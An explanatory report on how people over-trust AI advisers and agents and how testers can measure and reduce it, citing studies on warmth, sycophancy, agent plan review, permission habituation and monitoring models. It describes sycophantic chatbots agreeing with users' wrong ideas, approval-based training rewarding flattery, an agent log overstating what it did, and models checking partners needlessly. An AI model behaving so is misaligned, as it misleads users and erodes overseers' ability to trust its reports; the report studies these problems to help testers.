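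Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect of warmth on wrong answers because its effect on right answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, with warmth multiplying the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.9. It is more likely that warmth made people agree with the chatbot more whatever it told them. In the casting example, c and w would then rise together, so the same friendly wording could help users of a strong AI and harm users of a weak one.

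The experiment can't show whether warmth raised trust, because the researchers asked only about trust in chatbots generally and treated it as an existing trait. Warmth didn't change how often people checked other sources. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to believe, and four of those said it counted against the chatbot. The two versions also differed only fairly mildly, since participants rated even the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

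### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. It can raise trust because people who can't check an answer may judge it by whether it matches what they already believe, so an AI that repeats their opinion seems accurate.

Sycophancy can make people too sure of themselves, even if they reason well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) examines an AI that picks examples to fit the user's theory rather than from the world at large. Suppose someone trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences guesses "even numbers that go up by two", but the real rule is "any numbers that go up". The AI offers 10, 12, 14, which fits both rules.

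Suppose also that this sequence is ten times as likely to appear under the user's rule as under the real one, because the user's rule allows far fewer sequences. A user who was 50% sure of their guess and thinks the AI picked the example at random should become 91% sure. A second such example would make them 99% sure. The user has updated correctly on what they took to be evidence but is no closer to the truth. When Batista and Griffiths gave people random examples of the real rule in an experiment, some contradicted people's guesses. The researchers argue that sycophancy does harm by leaving such examples out.

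*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that agreement can make results worse. The researchers asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to improve two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a chatbot that corrected misconceptions for the other. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same description of what the student had misunderstood. The only difference was that the sycophantic one was instructed to support the student's ideas.

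The researchers measured each student's improvement on a scale where 0% meant the program performed no better than before and 100% meant it performed as well as one with every planted error fixed. Students averaged 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one (p = 0.003). They stated misconceptions to both about equally often and relied on both about equally, but they spent significantly more of their time acting on bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

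Trust ratings did not reflect this. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference in how agreeable the chatbots were. But they thought the corrective chatbot offered more alternative ideas and that their program had improved more with it. Some students who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed how they had asked their questions.

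The gap is probably larger than in ordinary use. A separate AI with access to the solutions had identified the students' misconceptions for the corrective chatbot. An ordinary chatbot that can disagree with users might still miss their mistakes. The researchers also had students write down their theories beforehand and encouraged them to raise those theories with the chatbot, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more wrong ideas to agree with.

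*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), found that people who used a sycophantic model had more confidence in its ability and integrity than people who used a less agreeable one. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, whether they imagined the conversation or had it live. The sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, which would be a bad result for a person who was in the wrong, but perhaps not for one who had been badly treated.

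#### The gap between approval and accuracy

Telling an AI to put accuracy before agreement can make people like it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful. The default persona had no special instructions, one persona was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic.

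In an automated test, each of the four personas answered factual questions, and then a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The number of right answers at the end differed greatly between personas. On a different test without that pressure, all four scored 53–54%, so the persona instructions had changed how easily the AI gave in but not its underlying accuracy.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Improvement in users' writing (on a scale of 0 to 5) |
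|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the personas. People trusted the objective persona less than the default one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). They also rated it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings.

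This is a gap between approval and accuracy, and it doesn't prove that people do worse with an AI they like more. The accuracy figures came from simulated arguments about facts. The trust ratings came from conversations about questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The people who rated the objective persona low had not seen it defend a correct answer that another persona would have abandoned.

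Naveed and Fain found no loss in the one task where they measured the quality of people's work. Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the revised emails without knowing which persona had given the feedback. After adjustment for first-draft quality, emails written with the objective persona scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the default (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). That rules out a large difference. But users may rarely have argued with feedback on an email, in which case the task was a weak test of the objective persona's advantage.

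People may also have disliked the objective persona's tone more than its disagreement. The instructions changed both its tone and its willingness to disagree, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If tone was the problem, a more tactful AI could keep both its accuracy and its users' trust.

#### Evidence that a sycophantic AI can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence against the fear that ordinary sycophancy makes decisions worse. Its 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to deciding how much money to give a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then talked to a default AI or a more sycophantic one before deciding, or decided without talking to an AI.

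The default AI was sycophantic: 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Even so, talking to it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% had expected the gap to grow. On tasks with a correct answer, the default AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. (For the other tasks, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because people with different preferences may be right to choose differently.)

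Making the AI more sycophantic removed most of the effect. When 77% of its arguments favoured the user's side, the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The more sycophantic AI also mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

These results are compatible with those of Bo and colleagues because the comparisons differ. A sycophantic AI can be better than no AI and still much worse than one that corrects its users. A tester who compares a sycophantic AI only with unaided work could therefore find a benefit but miss the larger benefit that an AI that corrects its users could provide.

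Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect an AI to take their side discount its support. In the number example, a user who knew the AI had picked 10, 12, 14 to match their guess would learn nothing from it and should stay 50% sure. The harm from sycophancy may therefore depend on whether users notice it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, which fits this explanation. But most students in the programming experiment used chatbots daily, and most didn't notice the sycophancy.

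### Fluent confidence

A confident tone can raise trust because people often judge an adviser's knowledge by how sure the adviser sounds. It is most likely to do harm when the AI would otherwise have sounded unsure about its wrong answers, because the user then loses a useful cue about which answers to check.

The evidence on confident wording is mostly indirect. In the financial experiment, seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. The extroverted adviser was also friendlier and more positive about the stocks, so something other than its confidence may have made people more willing to use it.

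Yazan and colleagues describe a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said that a chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Yazan and colleagues also cite research by Anderl and colleagues, in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and had more trouble spotting errors in the conversation. These studies compare chatbots with other sources, so they don't show what would happen if the same chatbot sounded more or less confident.

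The casting supplier therefore can't look up how much harm its new tone will do, so it has to run its own test. The sharp rise in w in that example was an assumption, and the real effect could be much smaller.

### Human-like presentation

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report that seeming competent raises trust in a chatbot far more than seeming warm or human. (Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that isn't human.) They varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. Fifty-eight people tried all nine combinations and rated each on a 7-point scale.

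| Change in the chatbot | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to maximal | +2.31 | No significant change |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +0.60 | +1.31 |

Nearly all of these gains in trust came from raising competence or warmth above the lowest level. Going from medium to maximal competence added 0.34 points, and the same change in warmth added almost nothing. This may help explain why extra friendliness has had modest effects in other experiments, since ordinary chatbots are already fairly warm.

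Several results suggest that seeming human isn't enough to earn trust. In one study, 57 people used chatbots that varied in empathy. They found a chatbot more human-like when it appeared to share their feelings, but they didn't trust it more. Their trust rose by about half a point when it showed that it understood their state of mind. Chatbots also seemed more human when discussing personal topics, such as relationships, than factual ones, but the topic had no significant effect on trust.

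The high trust in competent chatbots may have been justified, since a chatbot told to show minimal competence probably gave worse answers. The experiment collected only ratings and did not test whether people made better or worse decisions. But maximal warmth raised the chatbot's competence rating by 0.40 points. If friendliness makes an AI seem more capable than it is, people may over-trust its answers.

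Kadambi and colleagues measured human-likeness but did not vary it directly by giving the chatbot a face, a name or a voice. Their participants had an average age of 21, and all knew they were talking to an AI. Evidence on more obvious human features, such as a body or voice, is mixed. More people followed the humanoid robot in the Merced emergencies, but in Scott-Sharoni's work people were more likely to obey an AI that sounded robotic.

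### Training on approval

Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a reviewer's choice between two answers. They use these judgements to give each answer a score, called a reward signal, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Approval raises the score whether people liked an answer because it was right or because it was pleasant.

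An invented example shows how training on thumbs-up ratings could reward sycophancy. Suppose users are mistaken about something in 20 of every 100 conversations. Chatbot A always corrects them and chatbot B always agrees with them. In the other 80 conversations, both give the same right answers and get a thumbs-up 80% of the time, or 64 each. When users are mistaken, they give a thumbs-up to 60% of A's corrections and 75% of B's agreeing answers. A therefore gets 64 + 12 = 76 thumbs-up and B gets 64 + 15 = 79. Training on thumbs-up alone would favour B, even though B is wrong in 20 conversations where A is right.

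OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being excessively sycophantic. Bo and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, for weakening the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control. This is the most direct evidence that training on approval can reward sycophancy, but it is a company's explanation of one update. A stronger test would train two copies of a model that differed only in whether user approval counted towards the reward.

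Naveed and Fain cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user, even when those answers were no more truthful. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Training on approval would be expected to produce this pattern, although models could also pick up agreeable habits from the text they learn from.

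Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in models' sycophancy since 2024, whereas it should have risen steadily if more agreement kept winning more approval. Their participants also liked the more sycophantic AI slightly less than the default, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). These differences are tiny, but none gives a company a reason to make its AI more sycophantic.

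This seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people were more likely to return to a sycophantic model, but the two studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less agreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable default with a model more extreme than any they found on the market. Naveed and Fain found that ratings fell when they made the default less agreeable but did not rise when they made it more agreeable.

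Together, these results suggest that users' approval rises as an AI agrees with them more, up to about the level of agreement in today's chatbots, and then levels off. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that companies may already have matched their models to users' tastes. If so, training on approval is more likely to keep sycophancy at its current level than to increase it without limit. A developer that made its AI readier to correct people could see its ratings fall even as its answers improved. This reading is tentative because the experiments used different tasks and models.

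User approval does reflect some improvements. Participants in the 30-task experiment rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, a much larger difference than sycophancy made. But when a vendor reports that users prefer its new version, a buyer should ask whether that version gives in to them more often.

Without recruiting anyone, a tester can check whether an AI gives in to a user's wrong suggestions. The tester asks each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and records how often a right answer becomes wrong. In a test of this kind by Naveed and Fain, this happened 3.0% of the time with the objective persona and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. Under repeated pressure, the strongly sycophantic persona ended up with only 8.7% of its answers right, so a tester who challenges the AI just once could greatly underestimate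 how easily it gives in.

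## Testing AI agents that act on a person's behalf

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, so there is often no single recommendation for a person to accept or reject. Someone who trusts the agent may approve its plan after a glance, leave its actions unchecked and rarely step in. Errors then go uncorrected, as they do when people accept wrong advice, and some can't be undone. A shop owner can correct a wrong price on a website but can't recall an email the agent has sent to every customer.

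Agents also produce more than people can read, so a tester needs to find out whether people check the right parts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees of the AI company Anthropic would need half the working week to read all their agents' output.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99^20). A shop owner over-trusts the agent if they see it get 99% of steps right and expect it to get 99% of whole jobs right.

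### Measuring reliance on an agent

The measures for advice have close equivalents for agents:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Equivalent for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Wrong steps the person stopped or corrected ÷ all wrong steps | Wrong advice rejected |
| Needless interventions | Right steps the person blocked or changed ÷ all right steps | Right advice rejected |
| Checking time | Minutes spent reading plans, logs and results | Time spent on each case |
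| Task success | Jobs finished as the person wanted ÷ all jobs | Joint performance |

Suppose the shop owner gives the agent 100 jobs of 20 steps each, and 18 of the jobs contain one wrong step. The owner catches 6 of those errors but also changes 5 right steps, each in a job that would otherwise have succeeded. The number of successful jobs rises only from 82 to 83, even though the owner caught a third of the errors and changed only about one in 400 of the right steps. The owner may also have spent hours checking.

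A tester should record when the user caught each error, because catching a wrong email after the agent has sent it helps little. A tester who plants the errors knows how many there are to catch. Errors that occur naturally are more realistic, but someone has to read the agent's full log to find the ones the user missed.

Some of an agent's choices have no right answer to score against. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) measured reliance on such choices by randomising the agent's preference. Fifty specialists in working out causes from data analysed a policy with an AI coding agent. At each of four decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference therefore settled about 72% of the decisions, and the other 28% would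 match it half the time by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 percentage points.

This is heavy reliance, but it can't count as over-reliance when both options were defensible. Only 15% of people mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so asking them afterwards would have missed most of the reliance.

### Plausible plans with faults in them

Many agents show the user a plan before they start, which seems a good time to catch mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The simulated assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's, to write a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carry it out.

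Three of the plans had faults. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant could take only one action per step, but its plan put both transactions into a single step, so the assistant would leave one out.

He and colleagues divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could correct each action as the assistant carried it out, one could do both, and one could only watch. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

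People trusted the faulty plans as much as the good ones. He et al. report only how often trust matched the quality of the plan, but their scores imply that in the two groups that couldn't edit plans, about 87% of people trusted the faulty plans and about as many trusted the good ones. The researchers suggest the plans were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

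Those percentages overstate the harm, because a faulty plan didn't always lead to a bad result. Without any help, the assistant completed the credit card task 78% of the time despite a faulty plan. It completed the trip task only 6% of the time despite a plan rated as perfect, because it usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The study scored people's trust by the quality of the plan, so it counted people who trusted the credit card plan to work as wrong and people who trusted the trip plan as right. Testers who ask people whether a plan will work should score the answers by whether the assistant completed the task.

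The currency task gives clearer evidence of over-trust. The assistant never completed both transactions for people who couldn't edit the plan, but more than half of these people said afterwards that they trusted the execution.

Getting involved helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose task ended with a correct result.

| Task | Plan | Only watched | Corrected actions | Edited plan | Did both |
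|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay credit card | Faulty | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book TV repair | Faulty | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set alarms | Good | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights | Good | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip | Good | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing the plan significantly improved results on the currency task but significantly worsened them on the alarm task. Correcting the agent's actions significantly improved results only on the trip task, where people could reject the unsuitable itinerary. The differences between the averages were not significant.

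These results show both kinds of mistake. On the currency task, nearly nine in ten people who could edit the faulty plan still got a wrong result. On the alarm task, the plan needed no changes, and editing it lowered success by up to 20 points. Involvement also took more mental effort and made people less confident, but did not significantly change their scores on a trust questionnaire.

Today's agents would probably do better on all six tasks. Users would then have fewer faults to find in the plans, and needless edits would make up a larger share of their mistakes. So the case for letting people edit every plan may be weaker now than in this experiment.

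### Checking what an agent has done

Checking the work afterwards isn't much easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using a Microsoft system that operates a web browser. In the first, participants supervised several jobs at once. Their joint results with the agent were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the basket and the participant believed it, though the basket held only two.

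The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished job. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by saying the agent had approached the job reasonably.

The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). The study had only twelve participants, so it can't rule out a real gain in accuracy. But a tester who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the interface a clear success.

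Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent was working, and one noticed an error but decided it was acceptable. The researchers adjusted their scoring to allow for such changes. A tester could ask people to write down beforehand what would count as success, to make it easier to tell a real change of plan from an excuse for a mistake.

### Trusting an agent with some actions but not others

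A single trust score for an agent can hide large differences in trust between actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, and to rate their trust after each task. Trust was lowest (3.10 out of 5) when the agent emailed a professor, which was also the task where students most wanted the agent to ask before acting (4.65).

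The agent stayed within its instructions, because sending the email was part of the task, but the students objected that it hadn't shown them a draft first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and found it even when students rated the result a success.

A low rating of this kind isn't necessarily under-trust. A student might expect the agent to write a good email and still want to read it before it goes to a professor. Testers should ask separately whether people expect the agent to do the job correctly and whether they want it to ask before acting.

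Pochampally and colleagues think that trust fell because other people could see the email and nobody could take it back. They point out that trust did not fall as much when the agent checked coursework before submission, although the stakes were higher. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and looked for missing material, without submitting anything. The students may have trusted the agent more when it reported to them than when it acted for them.

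### How checking changes with experience

Software developers provide the best evidence of what happens over months, because they have used agents heavily and their approvals leave records. For *WAYPOINT* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten practitioners about the plans that coding agents write. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". But another spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line, so a quick approval can mean the person intends to check later.

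In a test with 16 developers, Felder and colleagues replaced ordinary plans with structured ones that people could edit and comment on. Developers reported more control over the agent's intended work but spent longer reviewing it.

The WAYPOINT paper cites a much larger study of how reviewers change over time, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews in open-source projects over seven months in 2025. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

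| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, perhaps because their backlog was growing.

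In January, reviewers approved agents' code about 7 percentage points less often than code written by people in the same projects. By June, they approved it 10 points more often, so they had not simply become more lenient about all code.

Anthropic has published similar figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests in March. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the approval rate had reached 97% by August, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

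People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. The Decoder reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

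### Over-trust or a sound response to better agents

Falling scrutiny is reasonable if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Checking is worthwhile when:

Chance of an error × chance of spotting it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes a developer five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes four hours. Checking saves time only if the error rate is above 5/(0.8 × 240), or about 2.6%. If a new version of the agent cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, the developer should stop checking. But if an error could delete a database and waste 200 hours, checking saves time at any error rate above about 0.05%. A sensible developer with a better agent would therefore stop checking minor steps but keep checking dangerous ones.

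Yu and colleagues think habituation explains their results better than a sensible change in trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also reduced their comments the most. This is weak evidence, since better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The size of the pull requests stayed about the same, but the researchers had no measure of code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. In their analysis, approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate.

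Claude Code users seem to check plans more closely than permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. That could be a sensible use of limited attention. However, users may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment were poor at recognising faulty plans.

An Anthropic experiment provides stronger evidence of habituation. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

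The commands were no safer late in the session, so people had become worse at catching unsafe ones. However, the participants were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report measuring participants' trust, so boredom could explain the result as well as over-trust could.

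A company that wants to know why its staff are checking less could collect four kinds of data:

| What to measure | If staff are responding soundly | If staff over-trust the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults in approved work | Stay rare or become rarer | Become more common |
| Planted errors caught | Fall mainly where errors are cheap | Fall for dangerous actions too |
| Errors that staff expect in the next 100 jobs | Close to the real number | Well below the real number |
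| Checking after the agent gets worse | Increases | Stays low |

Specialists could measure the faults by re-examining a random sample of approved work without knowing who approved it or when. The number of errors reviewers expect is the only direct measure of trust in the table. It is needed because an overworked reviewer could approve bad code even while expecting it to be bad.

### Whether people can supervise agents at all

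*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging each action the agent proposes, and information arrives faster than they can read it. They get tired and begin approving actions by habit. Because the agent does the work, they also lose practice and know less about the current state of the job, so they are least prepared when the agent most needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

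Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI on human feedback, so careless approvals that become part of that feedback could affect how the next generation of agents behaves. They conclude that developers should treat the mental demands on the supervisor as seriously as the agent's abilities.

Software could take over the routine approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as the standard starting mode in current versions. Given the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89%. The testers caught six commands that it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to only 89.6%.

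Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the modes themselves caused this difference, requiring human approval would make the agent more dangerous.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the experiment, which matters because a system that blocked every command would also have caught every dangerous one. In the real sessions, Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

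The reply also depends on people being bad at approving actions one by one, so accepting it means accepting much of the argument by Mitchell and colleagues. Checking by a second model works best for commands that are dangerous whatever the user wants. The model will have more trouble noticing that the agent has chosen a holiday the user would hate. To catch that kind of mistake, the person still has to understand the work, and handing over the routine checks gives them even less practice.

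It is less certain whether that loss of practice matters for AI agents, because Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on research into older forms of automation and partly on early studies of AI. A direct test would measure how well people find faults without help before and after several months of working with agents, and compare them with colleagues who did the work themselves.

### When the AI has to decide whom to rely on

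Agents increasingly work with people and other agents, so they can also rely on a partner too much or too little. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 invented scenarios. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job to an imperfect partner, check the partner's work, offer help or take over. The prompt stated how the partner behaved and what each action cost.

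The researchers used the same general kind of decision model as the table-clearing robot's planner, so they could calculate the best choice exactly. Only delegating a job, rather than taking it over, reveals how good the partner is. The evidence also has to be relevant to the job in question. In one scenario, an update changes how well a partner does one type of job, so its successes on another type don't show how well it now does the first.

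GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 56.5–81.5%. Some models also made much worse mistakes than others. Judging by the reported averages, a wrong choice by Claude Haiku 4.5 typically lost about 40% of the gap between the best and worst available actions, compared with about 12% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The most common fault in one group of scenarios was too much checking. In 32 cases where a check was not worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Six of the seven models chose a check that cost 0.30 units and reduced later losses by only 0.046. Across all the models, more than half of the unnecessary checks could not have reduced losses at all.

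A model can respond to evidence in the right direction and still rely on its partner too little. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a partner on a basic contract after a success and move to payment by results after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose payment by results after a success and an even more protective contract after a failure. Both would have passed a test that checked only whether they became more cautious after a failure.

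Planting errors in the partner's work would also have made these models look better than they are, because a model that checks everything will catch most of the errors. The test has to count needless checks too, just as it has to count needless interventions when a person supervises an agent.

Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, which corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Part of the models' difficulty was therefore deciding what to do even when they knew how reliable the partner was. In real work, an agent would also have to estimate that reliability, without a prompt that states the rules, so even the best model may do worse there than it did in the test.

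## Reducing over-trust and checking that it worked

Some remedies for over-trust lower people's trust in an AI generally, some make people think before they accept its advice, and others help them tell its good advice from its bad. The right remedy depends on whether people lose more by accepting the wrong number of the AI's answers (reliance loss) or by choosing badly which ones to accept (discrimination loss).

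| What the remedy changes | Examples | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| General trust | A warning; an early look at the AI's mistakes | Reliance loss, if people accept too much |
| Effort before accepting | Answering first; a delay; a second opinion | Reliance loss and lost effort, plus discrimination loss if the person can judge the case |
| Information about each case | The AI's confidence; its record on similar cases; an explanation that is easy to check | Discrimination loss |

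The evidence for these remedies is mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which the factor tested improved people's reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six with no clear effect. Forcing people to think and giving them a second opinion helped. The most common explanations, which show similar examples or the features that influenced the AI, had no effect, nor did displaying the AI's uncertainty. But nearly all of these findings rest on one or two studies. The finding on displayed uncertainty rests on one, and other experiments contradict it.

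### Lowering trust in general

A warning that an AI makes mistakes gives people a reason to doubt all its answers, but doesn't help them tell which are wrong. After the AI's change of tone, the invented casting inspector accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones when the two disagree. Suppose a warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points. The inspector now rejects 1.2 more wrong answers per hundred castings, but also 2.2 more right ones, so the score falls from 80.1 to 79.1. Reliance loss falls from 9.7 castings to 6.3, as the supplier hoped, but discrimination loss rises from 2.2 to 6.6.

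General warnings therefore suit an AI that is usually wrong when it disagrees with its users, or one whose mistakes are much more serious than theirs. But they may have little effect. In the Merced experiment on life-or-death decisions, most participants let a robot change their minds despite being warned about its limits.

Another way to lower trust is to let people see the AI fail before they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression among the factors that made reliance worse, citing a study that tested debugging an AI as a way to improve reliance. People who have watched an AI make mistakes may then reject its good advice too, which is also a risk with a robot that fails on purpose.

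### Making people think before they accept

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, which adds an obstacle before a decision so that people reason about it instead of going along with the AI. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose in medicine.

The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

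| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient but didn't significantly change overall accuracy, apparently because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. In every hundred meals, forcing therefore gained about five right answers on meals where the AI was wrong and lost about four on meals where it was right. On the meals the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had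 no AI.

Participants rated the forcing versions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences weren't statistically significant. People who reported more trust accepted more of the AI's wrong ingredients, but not significantly more of its right ones. That fits the argument that extra trust can do harm, though participants rated their trust only after using the AI.

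When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking hard. Among everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. When only the ingredient was scored, both groups improved by a similar amount.
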